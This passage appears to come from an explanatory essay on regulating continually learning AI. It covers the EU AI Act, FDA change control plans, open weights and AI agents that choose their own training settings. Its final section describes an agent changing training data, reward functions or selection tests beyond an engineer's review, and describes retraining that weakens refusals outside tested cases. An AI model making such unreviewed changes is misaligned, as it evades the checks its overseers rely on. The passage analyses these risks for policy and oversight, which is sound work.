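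The essay also partly answers its own argument. The risks are much smaller if updates are bounded, so the agent cannot drift arbitrarily far from the version that passed the tests, and legible, so people can read what it has learned. A developer could then filter what the agent retains, and remove its memories if its behaviour departs too far from the tested version. Continual learning could even help with oversight, since a developer who notices a fault could correct the agent without waiting for the next release.

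This reply is strongest for text memories, although reading them takes time. If an agent saves 50 notes a day, it has 9,000 after six months, and a person who spends ten seconds on each needs 25 hours to read them. A program can search them faster, but may miss notes that look harmless but change behaviour in combination. Text files are also easy to copy, so an unwanted habit could spread to other agents more easily than through weights. The essay also concedes that the hardest tasks, such as cancer research, might require unbounded changes to the weights, which would tempt companies to give up the safer design.

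If developers lose final control over a model's behavior, users may gain influence over it without gaining control of any settings. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer whose model does not discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent probably does not know what a learning rate is. The software company may control that setting, but it does not see most of the experience the model learns from. Wilf-Townsend worries that control would move from the people who understand these models best to people who can neither test nor repair them.

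### What the EU AI Act fixes

The European Union's AI Act deals directly with systems that continue to learn, but only if they count as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and in some regulated products such as medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

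The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by a European think tank, gives the full definition as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes in a learning system do not count if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule, adds that the first assessment must have covered them.

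For example, the provider of a hiring tool could declare that monthly retraining will keep its accuracy between 88% and 92%, and the gap in selection rates between men and women below 3 percentage points. If retraining moves accuracy from 90% to 91%, the provider needs no new assessment. If accuracy stays at 90% but the gap widens to 5 points, the change falls outside the declared range and may well count as a substantial modification, regardless of the learning rate.

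The documentation that Annex IV requires from the provider includes a detailed description of the changes determined in advance, the technical means of keeping the system compliant, test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. It must also cover the training methods and main design choices, so it may well include a learning rate, although Annex IV does not mention one.

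Article 15 also requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A hiring tool can easily create such a feedback loop. If it wrongly rejects graduates of a certain college, the employer never hires any, and the tool receives no evidence of its mistake. An agent that explores too little has the same problem. The employer could break the loop by having staff interview a small random sample of rejected applicants. People would then be setting the exploration rate and doing the exploration themselves.

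For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, Article 43 lets the provider assess the system and its declared range without an outside body. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that declares a very wide range can therefore change the system more freely later, but it must still show that the system meets the requirements throughout that range.

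Approving each system separately can also miss its effects on other systems. In another example from CERRE, a hospital uses software that estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and a second system on the ward uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first system's maker releases an update, declared in advance, that improves the estimates. The risk scores now mean something different from those the second system's maker tested it on, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

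Customers can also hold important settings. CERRE describes a retailer that uses the vendor's controls to lower the cut-off for shortlisting applicants. This could change the system's risks without retraining, and it is unclear whether it would count as a substantial modification. If it did, the retailer would legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

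Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It kept the exemption for changes determined in advance. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The Omnibus also created a separate category for systems that learn from their environment, so that outside assessors can be approved specifically to examine them.

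### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan for later changes with its first application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

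According to the 2024 text, which Innolitics reproduces, a plan should describe the intended changes, how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and their likely impact. For instance, a company that makes software to detect irregular heartbeats might plan to retrain it every three months. The company could promise to test each version on 2,000 recordings not used in training, and to release only versions that detect at least 95% of the irregular ones. The plan would not cover an update that made the software diagnose a different disease.

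The two systems compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | what the provider determined in advance | what the authorised plan describes |
| Check before release | conformity assessment, often by the provider itself | FDA reviews the plan, manufacturer tests each change |
| Record | technical documentation with signed test reports | the plan, with its methods and impact assessment |
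| Limit on the learning rate | none | none |

A legal limit on the learning rate would achieve little, because the nominal rate alone does not determine how much a system changes. Limits on results are easier to apply to different systems, but they protect only what somebody measures. Annex IV requires measurements of accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, but not of how well a system still responds to correction, so a provider could meet every declared target while its system loses plasticity.

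A learning medical device sold in Europe must satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's medical device law. In *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the two laws' assessment rules fit together for such devices.

### Open weights

All these arrangements assume that an identifiable person or organization controls the updates. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them controls every setting on their own copy. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

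Before publication, the developer can still influence how the model will respond to later training. It can filter dangerous information out of the original training data, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes as the strongest current defence against retraining for harmful purposes. It can also choose a weight decay that makes the model more or less plastic, but this affects useful and harmful retraining alike. Neither choice gives the developer any control after publication.

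Open weights can give more control to the organisation that downloads the model. If a hospital rents a model from a vendor, the vendor may replace it with a newer one, which may make different errors. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep the weights fixed and decide when to retrain. But it must also do the testing that the vendor would otherwise have done, and it may lack the staff.

The essay predicts that developers will release open agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is common. If these agents perform much better than bounded ones, companies that keep their weights private may feel pressure to follow. Legal liability would be only a partial remedy. Wilf-Townsend suggests holding users responsible if they deliberately modify a model to break the law, but notes that such users may be hard to find or unable to pay for the damage.

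### When an AI agent chooses the settings

Even when a company keeps the weights private, an AI system rather than a person may choose the settings. A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported by Axios in January 2026, found that AI systems were becoming "increasingly integral parts of the research pipeline" at leading AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

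Choosing hyperparameters is well suited to automation because a program can start many training runs and compare their scores. Population-based training did this in 2017, but it could change only the settings its designers had listed. An agent that writes code may also be able to change the training data, the reward function or the test used to pick the best run, and an engineer who reviews only the learning rate would miss those changes.

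The Georgetown researchers say that policymakers lack reliable information about how far companies have automated their research, and rely too heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. This makes it hard for outsiders to know which settings an agent may choose alone and which still need a person's approval.

Approval can also mean reviewing each training run, approving a range of settings, or checking only the finished model. If an agent proposes 400 runs and an engineer spends five minutes on each, the review takes more than 33 hours, so a company in a hurry will probably choose one of the other two options. Approving a range can work if the software that starts the runs enforces the range and the agent cannot change that software, as with the gates on self-edits. Checking only the finished model relies on the final tests, which may not reveal that a high learning rate has weakened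 the model's refusals in situations the tests do not cover.
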